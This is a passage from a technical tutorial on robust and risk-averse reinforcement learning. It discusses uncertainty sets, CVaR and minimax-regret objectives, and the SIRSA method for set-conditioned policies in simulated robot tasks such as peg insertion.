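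Rectangular sets can also make identification useless. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove that if a rectangular set is also convex and closed, some memoryless policy achieves the best worst-case return. In one example from the notes, a controller chooses between two actions at every second step. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the controller doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin each time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 if $\gamma = 0.9$. A controller that remembers the first outcome can choose correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.3. But making the set convex adds every success probability between 0 and 1. In the worst case the probability is one half, so the outcomes carry no information and the guarantee drops back to 2.4.

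Without rectangularity, the equation for $V$ generally fails. Grand-Clément shows that even checking whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some threshold can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. In the proof, the worst-case transitions keep the system away from the only rewarding state for as long as possible. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that only s-rectangular models are tractable in full generality.

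Uncertainty sets estimated from data tend to be non-rectangular, which makes them harder to work with. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the smallest possible confidence sets for large samples are non-rectangular ellipsoids. A designer who wants a rectangular set must therefore use a larger one than the data justify.

For continuous tasks, designers often approximate a transition-level set with several learned models. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fits an ensemble of neural networks to recorded data and, for each state and action, uses the network that predicts the worst outcome. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so the method is more cautious where it has less data. However, it can use different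 networks in consecutive states, so it can still combine incompatible predictions.

### Moving the uncertainty into the parameters

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker measured how much a designer gains by using known links between transitions in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (May 2026). In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command arrives with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the channels' unknown reliabilities, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known weights that depend on the rover's position.

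The usual approach counts how often each transition occurs and computes a separate confidence interval $[l, u]$ for its probability. Schnitzer and colleagues begin with the same intervals but treat each one as a constraint on the reliabilities:

$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u.$$

The uncertainty set contains only the values of $\theta$ that satisfy every constraint. Suppose the data put the probability between 0.70 and 0.76 at a position with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and between 0.50 and 0.56 at a position with weights 0.2 and 0.8. A third position, which the rover has never visited, has weights 0.5 and 0.5. The probability there is the average of the other two, so it must lie between 0.60 and 0.66, whereas a separate interval for each position would allow any value from 0 to 1.

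The designer chooses a permitted error probability $\delta$ (0.001 in the experiments), which the method divides equally among the intervals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameters lie in the set, so the worst-case value of any policy over the set is a lower bound on that policy's true value. This guarantee holds only if the formulas that link parameters to transitions are correct.

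The resulting set is not rectangular, so finding the best policy for it is still hard. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge it in ways that keep the guarantee but make the problem solvable:

- Nature may choose a different $\theta$ from the set for each state and action. This gives the tightest results but is often slow.
- The method computes the lowest and highest value that each distinct formula can take over the set, and uses these as intervals for the transition probabilities.
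- The method encloses the set in a box, with a separate range for each parameter, and computes the intervals from the box.

The comparison uses the same 100,000 simulated runs for every method. Each method gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model, and closer bounds are better. The table shows the largest version of each of five tasks. The value is a probability for the aircraft and rover tasks and an expected reward for the others.

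| Task | Separate intervals | Intervals from the parameter set | Intervals from a box around the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.550 to 0.928 |
| Betting game | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 | 24 to 687 |
| Mars rover | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | 0.044 to 0.922 |
| Glider | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 | 75.6 to 76.1 |

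On the rover task, separate intervals gave a lower bound of zero on the success probability, while the parameter set narrowed it to between about 0.60 and 0.64 and took 6% more computing time. On the glider task, the gap between the bounds fell from 464 times the true value to about 1% of it. When the current uncertainty guided data collection, the parametric methods needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach the same guarantee.

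The box did much worse on some tasks because it discards the links between parameters. Data may determine the sum of two reliabilities precisely but leave each one very uncertain, and a box cannot represent that constraint on the sum. This limitation is relevant to SIRSA, whose sets also give each parameter its own range.

These methods need a finite number of states and known formulas. A robot arm has continuous states and is usually modeled with a simulator instead of formulas. Xie and colleagues therefore draw contexts from the set and simulate whole episodes with each one. The peg and the arm's movement strength stay the same throughout each episode, so the training data doesn't include impossible cases where they change partway through.

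### Choosing the parameters and their full ranges

A parametric set covers only the parameters the designer lists. If the simulator leaves out play in a joint, no range for mass or friction will make up for it. A transition-level set can include such deviations without naming their cause. Schnitzer and colleagues' method uses the data to give a partial warning of such omissions. If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, the set is empty, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the model is correct. An empty set is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, and the designer can fall back on separate intervals.

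The list of uncertain parameters should include every parameter that varies between machines and could change the best action. Even parameters that the controller can identify quickly belong on it, because the identification model can estimate only listed parameters. A parameter whose value hardly affects the return can stay at its standard value.

The full range of each parameter sets the outer limits of training. Xie and colleagues used these:

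| Task | Parameter | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Obstacle size | 0.025 to 0.075 |
| | Velocity | 0.06 to 0.1 |
| Minitaur | Torso mass | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| | Leg mass | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| | Failure rate, for each of 4 legs | 0 to 1 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso mass | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| | Joint friction | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| | Failure rate, for each of 6 joints | 0 to 1 |
| Peg insertion | Movement strength | 0.5 to 1.5 |
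| | Peg size | 0.0125 to 0.0225 |

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. The negative masses must be changes from a standard value. The failure rates are less demanding than they look because Xie and colleagues describe only one leg or joint as prone to failure in any given task. If the other rates are then zero, most of the listed combinations never occur.

### The shape of a set

Xie and colleagues describe each set by a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, and call it an $\ell_1$-ball. An $\ell_1$-ball limits the sum of the deviations across all parameters, so a context can reach the limit in one parameter only if every other parameter is at its centre. However, their test of wrong initial sets implies that the set is a box. They move every parameter away from its centre at once, by $1+r$ times its width, and use $r$ to measure how far the context lies outside the set. With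 eight parameters and $r = 0.25$, such a context is a quarter of a width outside the box in each parameter, but its total deviation is ten times what an $\ell_1$-ball would allow.

A box is therefore the more sensible reading:

$$\Xi = \{\, c : |c_i - \mu_i| \le \sigma_i \ \text{for every parameter } i \,\}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the distance from the centre to either edge. The choice of shape matters more as parameters are added, because an $\ell_1$-ball fills half of the corresponding box when there are two parameters but only 1/40,320 of it when there are eight.

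In the peg task, the full range for movement strength has a centre of 1.0 and a width of 0.5, and the full range for peg size has a centre of 0.0175 and a width of 0.005. If the range for movement strength shrinks to 1.2 ± 0.05 while the range for peg size stays the same, a box can easily represent the result.

The number of parameters also has a strong effect on volume. The half-cheetah has eight, so a box half as wide as the full range in each parameter covers only

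$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

of the full volume. With two parameters, it would cover 25%. Modest progress on every parameter can therefore rule out nearly all combinations. The same arithmetic makes the training sets sparse.

### Drawing the training sets

The training objective averages a policy's performance over sets drawn from a distribution $p(\Xi)$, so the policy trains little on kinds of sets that are rare in it, even if the operator will often supply them. The distribution should include wide sets, like those at the start of an episode, and sets that are narrow in some parameters and wide in others, like those that partial identification produces.

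For the point mass, Xie and colleagues trained on 20 sets with 3 contexts drawn from each, or 60 contexts in all. For each of the other three tasks, they used 80 sets with 10 contexts from each, or 800 in all.

Eighty training sets cover a two-parameter space fairly densely, but not the half-cheetah's eight-parameter space. If each set were half as wide as the full range in every parameter, the 80 sets could cover at most 31% of the volume, even with no overlap. Samples from within a set can also miss its worst region. If the worst case occurs only when all eight parameters fall in the unfavourable half of their ranges, a random context has a 1 in 256 chance of meeting that condition, and a sample of ten has only about a 4% chance of including such a context.

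Low coverage matters less if the return changes smoothly with the parameters or depends mainly on a few of them, because the networks can then generalise between the sampled contexts. Where the return changes sharply, as it does at the largest peg size that fits a hole, the networks need samples on both sides of the threshold. A designer can therefore draw more contexts near such thresholds and fewer elsewhere.

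### Where the initial set comes from

The operator has to supply SIRSA with an initial uncertainty set at the start of each episode, for example from manufacturing tolerances, an inspection or earlier data.

With data, the operator can set the size of the uncertainty set by choosing a confidence level. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) builds a confidence region from an observed history, so that a policy's worst-case guarantee holds with a chosen probability. Iyengar uses regions based on relative entropy (KL divergence) and advises against simple distance limits on transition probabilities, because statistical theory does not show how large to make them.

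Iyengar also tested such sets in simulated problems where the controller decides when to stop a random process and collect a reward. Policies built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less reward than the ordinary policy on the estimated model, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that even a crude guess at the uncertainty level greatly improved the worst-case travel time.

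The uncertainty set for a physical parameter can be simple to calculate. If 40 of 100 test commands to a Minitaur leg fail, a standard 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. With several parameters, the chances that each interval misses its true value add up, so eight separate 95% intervals guarantee only a 60% probability of containing all eight true values. To guarantee 95% overall, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.4%.

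The operator also has to decide whether the set describes uncertainty about one object or variation across many. More tests of one leg narrow the interval for that leg's failure rate. But measuring a thousand pegs does not narrow the range for the next peg, which can still be any size the factory produces. A confidence interval for the average peg would be far too narrow, so the set has to cover the spread of individual pegs unless someone measures the peg before the episode starts.

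### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

When an uncertainty set is too wide, the policy's behaviour typically doesn't change when the task gets easier. For example, the point mass went around a small obstacle by following the edge of the largest possible one. With a set-conditioned policy, the designer can check for this in simulation without retraining, by keeping the true context fixed and narrowing the set around it. If the return rises sharply, the extra width was substantially reducing performance.

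Xie and colleagues' half-cheetah results suggest how much a wide uncertainty set can lower returns. EPOpt, the single-set counterpart of Multi-Set EPOpt, had to be robust to the full range and averaged a return of 2717 on new, smaller sets, while Multi-Set EPOpt averaged 4477. Multi-Set EPOpt also had the higher worst-case return, 3806 against 2272, since the worst member of a smaller set is usually milder than the worst member of the full range. However, the worst-case return of WCPG, another risk-sensitive method, rose only from 3747 to 3871 when given the set, which is within the margin of error. How much a wide set lowers returns therefore depends a lot on the training method.

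If an uncertainty set is too narrow, the policy takes risks that are safe only inside the set. Simulated tests will not reveal this if the designer draws the test contexts from the same set. On the real machine, the designer may see movements that no context in the set can explain, or estimates that drift to the edge of the set and then outside it. These signs appear only for parameters that affect the data, so if the set for peg size is too narrow, the designer first finds out when the peg jams.

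This suggests setting wide ranges for parameters that the controller can identify quickly, because the history will soon narrow them. For parameters that it can identify only late and that have serious consequences, extra width does harm only when it changes the decision. Suppose the hole in the near box takes pegs up to 0.017 and the set is centred on 0.0155. With a width of 0.001, the largest plausible peg is 0.0165, and the near box is safe. With a width of 0.002, the largest is 0.0175, and a cautious policy goes to the far box. Widening the set further does not change the decision, since the far box takes every peg. A gauge that brings the width back to 0.001 before the episode starts would make the near box safe again, but one that only reduces it from 0.004 to 0.002 would not help.

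## Choosing how cautious the policy should be

An uncertainty set contains the plausible contexts but doesn't specify how a policy should trade off returns between them. The designer therefore needs a rule that combines a policy's returns across the set into a single score. This rule determines how much return the policy gives up in favourable contexts to do better in bad ones.

### Four ways to score a policy

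Let $V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_\pi^c]$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and let every context in the set $\Xi$ be equally likely. There are four main candidates:

- The average return is $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \Xi}\left[V_c(\pi)\right]$.
- The worst-case return is $\min_{c \in \Xi} V_c(\pi)$.
- CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the contexts.
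- The worst-case regret is $\max_{c \in \Xi} \left[V_c(\pi^*_c) - V_c(\pi)\right]$, the largest shortfall against the oracle. The policy should make this one small.

CVaR covers the range between the first two. If $q_u$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of the contexts do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi, \Xi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The formula follows *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021). Xie and colleagues instead average over all contexts whose return is at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. The two versions agree if returns vary smoothly across the set, but the second can include more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the contexts if many share the same return, as they do when a large group of pegs fit. SIRSA's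 training procedure avoids this problem because it draws $N$ contexts and averages the lowest $\alpha N$ of their predicted returns, which approximates the integral.

CVaR can also be written as a game against an opponent who reweights the contexts:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi, \Xi) = \min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \Xi}\left[w(c)\, V_c(\pi)\right], \qquad 0 \le w(c) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \Xi}[w(c)] = 1.$$

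The opponent can multiply the probability of any context by at most $1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ it can make the bad contexts twice as common as they are in the set. This limit is useful because the assumption that all contexts are equally likely is usually a guess.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) reviews the known faults of simpler risk measures. A percentile does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. Penalising variance can lower a policy's score even when its results improve in every case, because the improvement may also increase the variance.

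### The peg task with numbers

A made-up example shows how these scores work. Suppose the near box gives a reward of 40 if the peg fits and 0 if it doesn't, the far box always gives 25, and 80% of the contexts in the set are small pegs.

The near box has the better average, $0.8 \times 40 = 32$. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ averages only the worst half of the contexts. For the near box, that half includes all the large pegs, which are 20% of the set, and small pegs for the other 30%. The near box therefore scores $(0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 40)/0.5 = 24$, one point less than the far box. In general, the near box scores $40(1 - 0.2/\alpha)$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.2, and 0 when it is smaller.

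| $\alpha$ | Near box | Far box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 32 | 25 | Near |
| 0.75 | 29.3 | 25 | Near |
| 0.5 | 24 | 25 | Far |
| 0.25 | 8 | 25 | Far |
| Near 0 (worst case) | 0 | 25 | Far |

The choice flips at $\alpha = 0.2/0.375 \approx 0.53$. Arms trained at 0.6 and 0.9 behave alike, as do arms trained at 0.01 and 0.5. A designer who adjusts $\alpha$ in small steps may therefore see no effect for many steps and then a complete change of behaviour.

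If every peg in the set is small, the near box scores 40 at any $\alpha$ and always wins. The right box therefore depends on the set as well as on $\alpha$, which is why the policy must be told the set. The multi-set objective of Xie and colleagues expresses this as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\Xi \sim p(\Xi)}\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi, \Xi)\right],$$

where $p(\Xi)$ is the distribution of training sets.

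Suppose half of the training sets contain the 80% mixture, the other half contain only small pegs, and $\alpha = 0.25$. A policy that receives the set as input goes to the far box for the mixture and to the near box otherwise, and averages $(25 + 40)/2 = 32.5$. A policy that doesn't receive the set has to use the same box for both. It would average $(8 + 40)/2 = 24$ with the near box and 25 with the far box, so it always goes to the far box and gets 15 less than the first policy on every set of small pegs.

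The objective is cautious within each set but takes a plain average across sets, so even a very low $\alpha$ gives little protection on a rare kind of set.

### Return against regret

Worst-case return and worst-case regret can favour different boxes, as in the earlier example with holes 5 and 40 steps away. The same happens here if the far box pays only 15. The worst-case return still favours it, 15 against 0, but worst-case regret favours the near box:

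| | Regret with a small peg | Regret with a large peg | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near box | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Far box | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Regret includes missed gains as losses, so if a near box gives a reward of 40, minimising regret favours the near box whenever the far box gives less than 20.

This is reasonable if the lost reward is the only harm from a jam. If a jam also does damage worth $d$, the near box's worst-case regret rises to $15 + d$, and the far box has the lower worst-case regret once $d$ exceeds 10. A designer who uses regret therefore has to include the damage in the reward. Leaving it out matters less with worst-case return in this example, because the policy that maximises worst-case return avoids the jam anyway.

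Worst-case return has a different weakness when some contexts are hopeless. Suppose the set includes an arm so weak that it cannot reach either box within 50 steps. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so a good policy and a useless one score the same. CVaR has the same problem whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than the hopeless share of the set. Regret avoids it because the oracle also earns 0 in a hopeless context, which makes the shortfall there zero.

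Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) observed this in training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their agent was a mouse searching for cheese in mazes chosen by an automatic procedure. When the procedure favoured mazes with low returns, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in around 80% of the mazes it stored in most runs, compared with about 18% of mazes from the usual generator. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary mazes. Methods that favoured mazes with high regret did better, although they did not always find the best policy under that objective.

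Regret is hard to optimise, though. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the single policy with the lowest worst-case regret over a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard, at least for policies without memory or randomness. They also study cases where the operator learns the true environment just before the start and can pick from a few prepared policies. The largest drop in regret came from adding a second policy, which often brought it nearly to zero. The peg task is an extreme example, because one policy for each box brings the regret to zero if someone measures the peg first.

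Xie and colleagues aim to minimise the worst-case gap, a form of regret, but train SIRSA on the CVaR of returns, which affects how to read its results. If the oracle's return is the same in every context, regret is a constant minus the return, so the two objectives give the same ranking in the worst case. In the peg task, the oracle's return is much higher with a small peg, so the rankings can differ. If the far box is worth 15, maximising the CVaR of return means choosing the far box once $\alpha$ falls below 0.32, even though the near box has lower worst-case regret.

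A good worst-case return for SIRSA is therefore not evidence of low regret. Measuring regret requires subtracting SIRSA's return from the oracle's in each context and taking the largest difference. Comparing their worst returns doesn't measure this, because the two can occur in different contexts.

A designer who wants low regret could also train for it by ranking the sampled contexts by their shortfall against the oracle instead of by their return. This change to SIRSA is untested, but simulation can supply the oracle. The change would make the policy bolder in the original example, where the far box yields 25. The average of the worst shortfalls is smaller for the near box until $\alpha$ drops below 0.33, whereas CVaR of return starts to favor the far box at 0.53.

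### Uncertainty about the context and chance within it

An attempt at the near box can fail because the peg is too big or because the arm slips with a peg that fits. Not knowing the peg's size is uncertainty about the context, which the literature calls epistemic, and measuring the peg would remove it. Whether the arm slips depends on chance within the environment, so that uncertainty, called aleatoric, remains even when the context is known.

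Suppose every peg in the set is small, but one attempt in five at the near box slips and earns nothing. The arm then earns 40 there in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest, as with the mixed set. SIRSA still treats the two cases differently because it ranks contexts with a critic, a network that predicts the expected return for a given state, action and context. This expectation averages over slips, so every context has a predicted return of 32 at the near box. CVaR is therefore 32 at any $\alpha$ and the arm goes to the near box, whereas with the mixed set at $\alpha = 0.5$ it goes to the far one.

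The better treatment depends on how often the policy runs in the same environment. Rigter notes that averaging over chance suits a policy that runs there many times, because good and bad luck even out. An arm that inserts the same small peg a thousand times will slip about 200 times and earn close to 32 per attempt, while an arm with a large peg will fail every time. But if each peg gets a single attempt and each failure is expensive, the operator loses the same amount whether the cause was a slip or a large peg, so the objective should count both.

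Rigter and colleagues developed a method that accounts for both uncertainty about the model and randomness in transitions. They start from a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the history so far. The agent begins with a prior distribution over possible models of its environment and updates it by Bayes' rule after each transition. The method maximises the CVaR of the total return, which varies because of both sources of uncertainty.

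They prove that this amounts to playing against an opponent with a single budget for both kinds of uncertainty. The opponent can multiply the prior probability of a model by a factor $\delta$ and the probabilities of the $H$ transitions in an episode by factors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_H$, as long as

$$\delta \, \xi_1 \xi_2 \cdots \xi_H \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the budget is 20. The opponent could use it to make a bad model 4 times as likely and a run of bad luck within that model 5 times as likely. The agent's caution changes as the opponent uses this budget. If the opponent has used all of it to make one unlucky event more likely and that event happens, the agent maximises its average return from then on.

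One experiment used a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown. It averages 10/11 under the prior, but most of the prior's weight is near 0 or 1, so the game is probably very favourable but occasionally hopeless. An agent that plans with the average chance calculates a 0.8% probability of two losses in a row. Under the full prior, the probability is about 5%, because a first loss suggests that the chance of winning is low.

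This difference was decisive for agents trained to protect the worst 3% of outcomes. The agent that planned with the average chance lost all its money in the worst 3% of 2000 test games, while the agent that used the full prior hardly bet and kept an average of 9.98 in its worst 3%. An unknown context makes failures cluster, and a planner that replaces the context with its average value does not account for this clustering.

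This protection lowered the average return in a second experiment, where a car chose between roads with unknown travel times. Maximising the average gave a mean return of 50.2 overall, but only 5.6 in the worst 3% of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the return in the worst 3% rose to 23.5 while the overall mean fell to 29.6. A less cautious setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ gave an overall mean of 38.3.

The method plans by searching a tree of possible histories that grows exponentially with episode length. In the car task, it searched at most 10 steps ahead and took about four minutes per episode at $\alpha = 0.03$, so it is impractical for a robot-arm task with 50 steps and continuous movements. For such tasks, a designer who cares about slips could keep SIRSA's structure but replace its critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

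### How caution fades as data arrive

Even with a fixed $\alpha$, an agent becomes less cautious as it collects data. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) work out how quickly this happens. Their agent holds a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities and, at each step, values an action by the CVaR of its expected outcome over that posterior. This makes it cautious about uncertainty in the transition probabilities, but not about the randomness of the transitions themselves.

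Their $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction, with values near 1 the most cautious. Converted so that a small $\alpha$ means more caution, their theorem shows that for large amounts of data the agent undervalues each step in state $s$ by about

$$\gamma \, \frac{\mathrm{sd}_s}{\sqrt{N_s}} \cdot \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}_s$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and $N_s$ is the number of times the agent has observed the policy's action in state $s$. The functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The last factor is 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.06 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.05 thus makes the agent about 2.6 times as pessimistic, and offsetting this takes roughly 6.7 times as much data.

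The theorem requires data on every state the policy visits to keep growing in proportion to the total. In the peg task, caution about the strength of the arm's movements would therefore fade quickly, while caution about the peg's size would not fade until after the policy chooses a box. A set-conditioned policy behaves the same way. As the range for movement strength narrows, the worst contexts in the set become almost the same as the average ones, and a low $\alpha$ stops making a difference. The designer therefore doesn't need to raise $\alpha$ during an episode.

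Reducing caution over time is appropriate only while the context stays fixed. In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) found that trading policies trained with a fixed hidden parameter became specialised to their estimate of that parameter and performed poorly when it shifted.

The same value of $\alpha$ can also produce different levels of caution in different methods. Wang and Zhou apply CVaR at every step, which is more cautious than applying it once to the total cost. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each of which goes well or badly with equal probability. The total cost is 4 if both go badly, and the next-worst outcome costs 2. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR of the total cost is the average of these, 3. Applying CVaR at each step gives 4, because the worst half of the outcomes at each step is the bad one. The gap can become very large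 over long episodes, so a designer should not copy a value of $\alpha$ from one method to another.

### Setting alpha

The best level of caution depends on how hard it is to recover from a failure. Wang and Zhou tested this by varying the chance of climbing out of a hole on each attempt in Frozen Lake, a small grid world with slippery ice and four holes. When the chance was 0.1, escaping took about ten attempts, and the best of their four settings was the most cautious, equivalent to $\alpha = 0.01$. When the chance was 0.6 or 0.8, the best setting was equivalent to $\alpha = 0.2$. Their algorithm also samples more models when $\alpha$ is low, which makes it explore less, so these results reflect reduced exploration as well as caution.

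In a related experiment with repeated choices between ten options, the most cautious setting had the lowest total regret early on and the highest by the end. Strong caution is therefore most useful when data are scarce, as they normally are for a controller with one short episode.

The designer can derive $\alpha$ for a specific decision by asking an operator what share of pegs they would allow to jam. In the original peg example, the near box is the better choice if the share of large pegs is below $0.375\alpha$. An operator who only cares about the average ($\alpha = 1$) would accept jams with up to 37.5% of pegs. With the same payoffs, an operator who would accept at most 10% needs $\alpha = 0.1/0.375 \approx 0.27$. The designer can check the payoffs by asking about a second decision. If the answer gives a very different $\alpha$, the payoffs leave out something the operator cares about.

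The reweighting form of CVaR also suggests setting $\alpha$ to about one third or lower if the true share of bad contexts could be up to three times their share of the set. This protects only against contexts that are sampled in training. SIRSA draws 50 contexts for each estimate, so at $\alpha = 0.02$ the estimate uses only one context, and a type that makes up 1% of the uncertainty set is missing from about 60% of the draws of 50. Very low values of $\alpha$ also make training harder.

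The designer shouldn't pick $\alpha$ by its score on the final test. Xie and colleagues ran SIRSA at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and reported the best result for each task, which for two of the four tasks came from $\alpha = 1$, the plain average. This is a fair way to find out what the method can do, but it treats $\alpha$ as a tuning parameter and not as a statement about acceptable losses. It also uses results on the test sets, which an operator doesn't have in advance. Separate validation sets would avoid relying on test results. The designer should still decide first which losses are acceptable, then look for the training settings that best meet that requirement, even if the $\alpha$ used in training differs from the one in the requirement.

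The people who bear the losses have the best claim to decide which are acceptable, since this is not a technical question. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A planner could choose a milder treatment for everyone, but it may be better to let each patient decide which risk to take. In a factory, the equivalent of the patient is whoever pays for jammed pegs and lost time. If a failure could injure workers or bystanders, a safety authority or the people exposed should set the limit, because the operator's own risk tolerance is not a sufficient guide.

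SIRSA fixes $\alpha$ during training, so changing how cautious the policy is requires training a new one. Multi-Set WCPG, which Xie and colleagues compared with SIRSA, takes $\alpha$ as an input alongside the uncertainty set and trains on values drawn from between 0 and 1. An operator could use the same policy with a high $\alpha$ for cheap pegs and a low $\alpha$ for expensive ones.

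## Training the identification model and the policy together

SIRSA trains an identification model to narrow the uncertainty set from the history and a policy to act on the set that remains, both in one training loop in simulation. The split between identification and control comes from the 2017 method of Yu and colleagues, whose universal policy takes the physical parameters as an input and acts on estimates from a separate network.

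### The universal policy with online identification

Yu and colleagues first tried training separate policies for different parameter values and then fitting a single model to all of them. The model often generalised poorly, because in fast tasks a small change in a parameter can require very different movements. A single network that took the parameters as additional inputs worked better and performed about as well as policies each trained for one parameter value.

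Their identification network needs only the last three time steps, the shortest history from which it can learn dynamics that involve acceleration. In simulation, the combined controller balanced a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass, threw a block of unknown mass to a target height, and swung up a pole of unknown length and weight. It also controlled a one-legged hopper on floors with unknown friction. The universal policy for the hopper had trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0 but performed well only from about 0.6 upwards, even when given the true friction value, so better estimates would not have helped on slippery floors.

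The policy did better with the network's estimates than with the true values when the poles were longer and heavier than any in training. The estimates must therefore have been inaccurate in a way that helped the policy, so a high return is weak evidence that an identification network is accurate.

A point estimate also leaves out how much evidence supports it. An output of 0.0155 for the peg's size may be based on evidence or may only be the average of all plausible sizes. The universal policy receives the same number in both cases, so it has to act the same way, even if only the first case justifies going to the near box.

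*BAPR* (2026), a method for machines whose conditions change as they run, cites the 2017 method and rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 technique for legged robots, as earlier examples of this two-part design. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, describes inferring conditions from recent history as an alternative to a policy that performs well under every condition. It also notes that a policy must tolerate any uncertainty that measurements don't resolve.

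### How SIRSA updates the uncertainty set

The simulator supplies the true context of every training episode. Xie and colleagues use it to train an ensemble of $B = 4$ identification networks, here called predictors. Each predictor $f_j$ takes the centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ of the current set, along with a history $h$, and outputs an estimate of the context. Training minimises the squared error,

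$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_j(\mu, \sigma, h) - c\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over the training data and the four predictors. The predictors have the same structure and objective, so they differ mainly through the randomness of training.

The mean of the four estimates becomes the centre of the new set, and their standard deviation becomes its width:

$$\mu' = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} f_j(\mu, \sigma, h), \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(f_j(\mu, \sigma, h) - \mu'\right)^2}.$$

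The calculation treats each parameter separately. At the next time step, the predictors receive $(\mu', \sigma')$ as their input set, and the process repeats.

For example, suppose the initial range for movement strength is 1.0 ± 0.5. After one movement, the predictors output 1.10, 1.30, 1.15 and 1.25. Their mean is 1.20 and their standard deviation is about 0.08, so the new range is 1.20 ± 0.08. After another movement, they output 1.18, 1.22, 1.17 and 1.23, and the range narrows to about 1.20 ± 0.025. The new range doesn't have to lie inside the old one, so the estimate can move outside the initial range if that range was wrong.

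The main text of the 2022 paper specifies the predictors' input as a history of several transitions, but its appendix specifies a single transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The difference matters for parameters that take many steps to identify. A single transition shows only whether a Minitaur leg failed on that step, so the centre and width of the set would have to store all earlier evidence about the leg's failure rate. The width would also have to reflect how much evidence supports the centre, because otherwise the predictors could not compute how far one new observation should move it.

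### How the policy learns from the worst contexts

The policy network takes the state and the current set and outputs an action. The critic, $Q(s, a, c)$, guides its training. The critic can use the true context $c$ because SIRSA runs only the predictors and the policy after training.

SIRSA trains the critic with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the actions so that the policy keeps exploring. The critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the target

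$$\hat{Q} = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $V(s')$ is a slowly updated estimate of the value of the next state.

To update the policy in a given state, SIRSA draws $N = 50$ contexts from the current set and uses the critic to predict the return of the policy's action in each one. It sorts the contexts from lowest to highest predicted return, $\tilde{c}_{[1]}, \dots, \tilde{c}_{[N]}$, and keeps the first $k = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The average over these contexts estimates CVaR:

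$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q\left(s, a, \tilde{c}_{[i]}\right).$$

SIRSA then changes the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction that raises this average:

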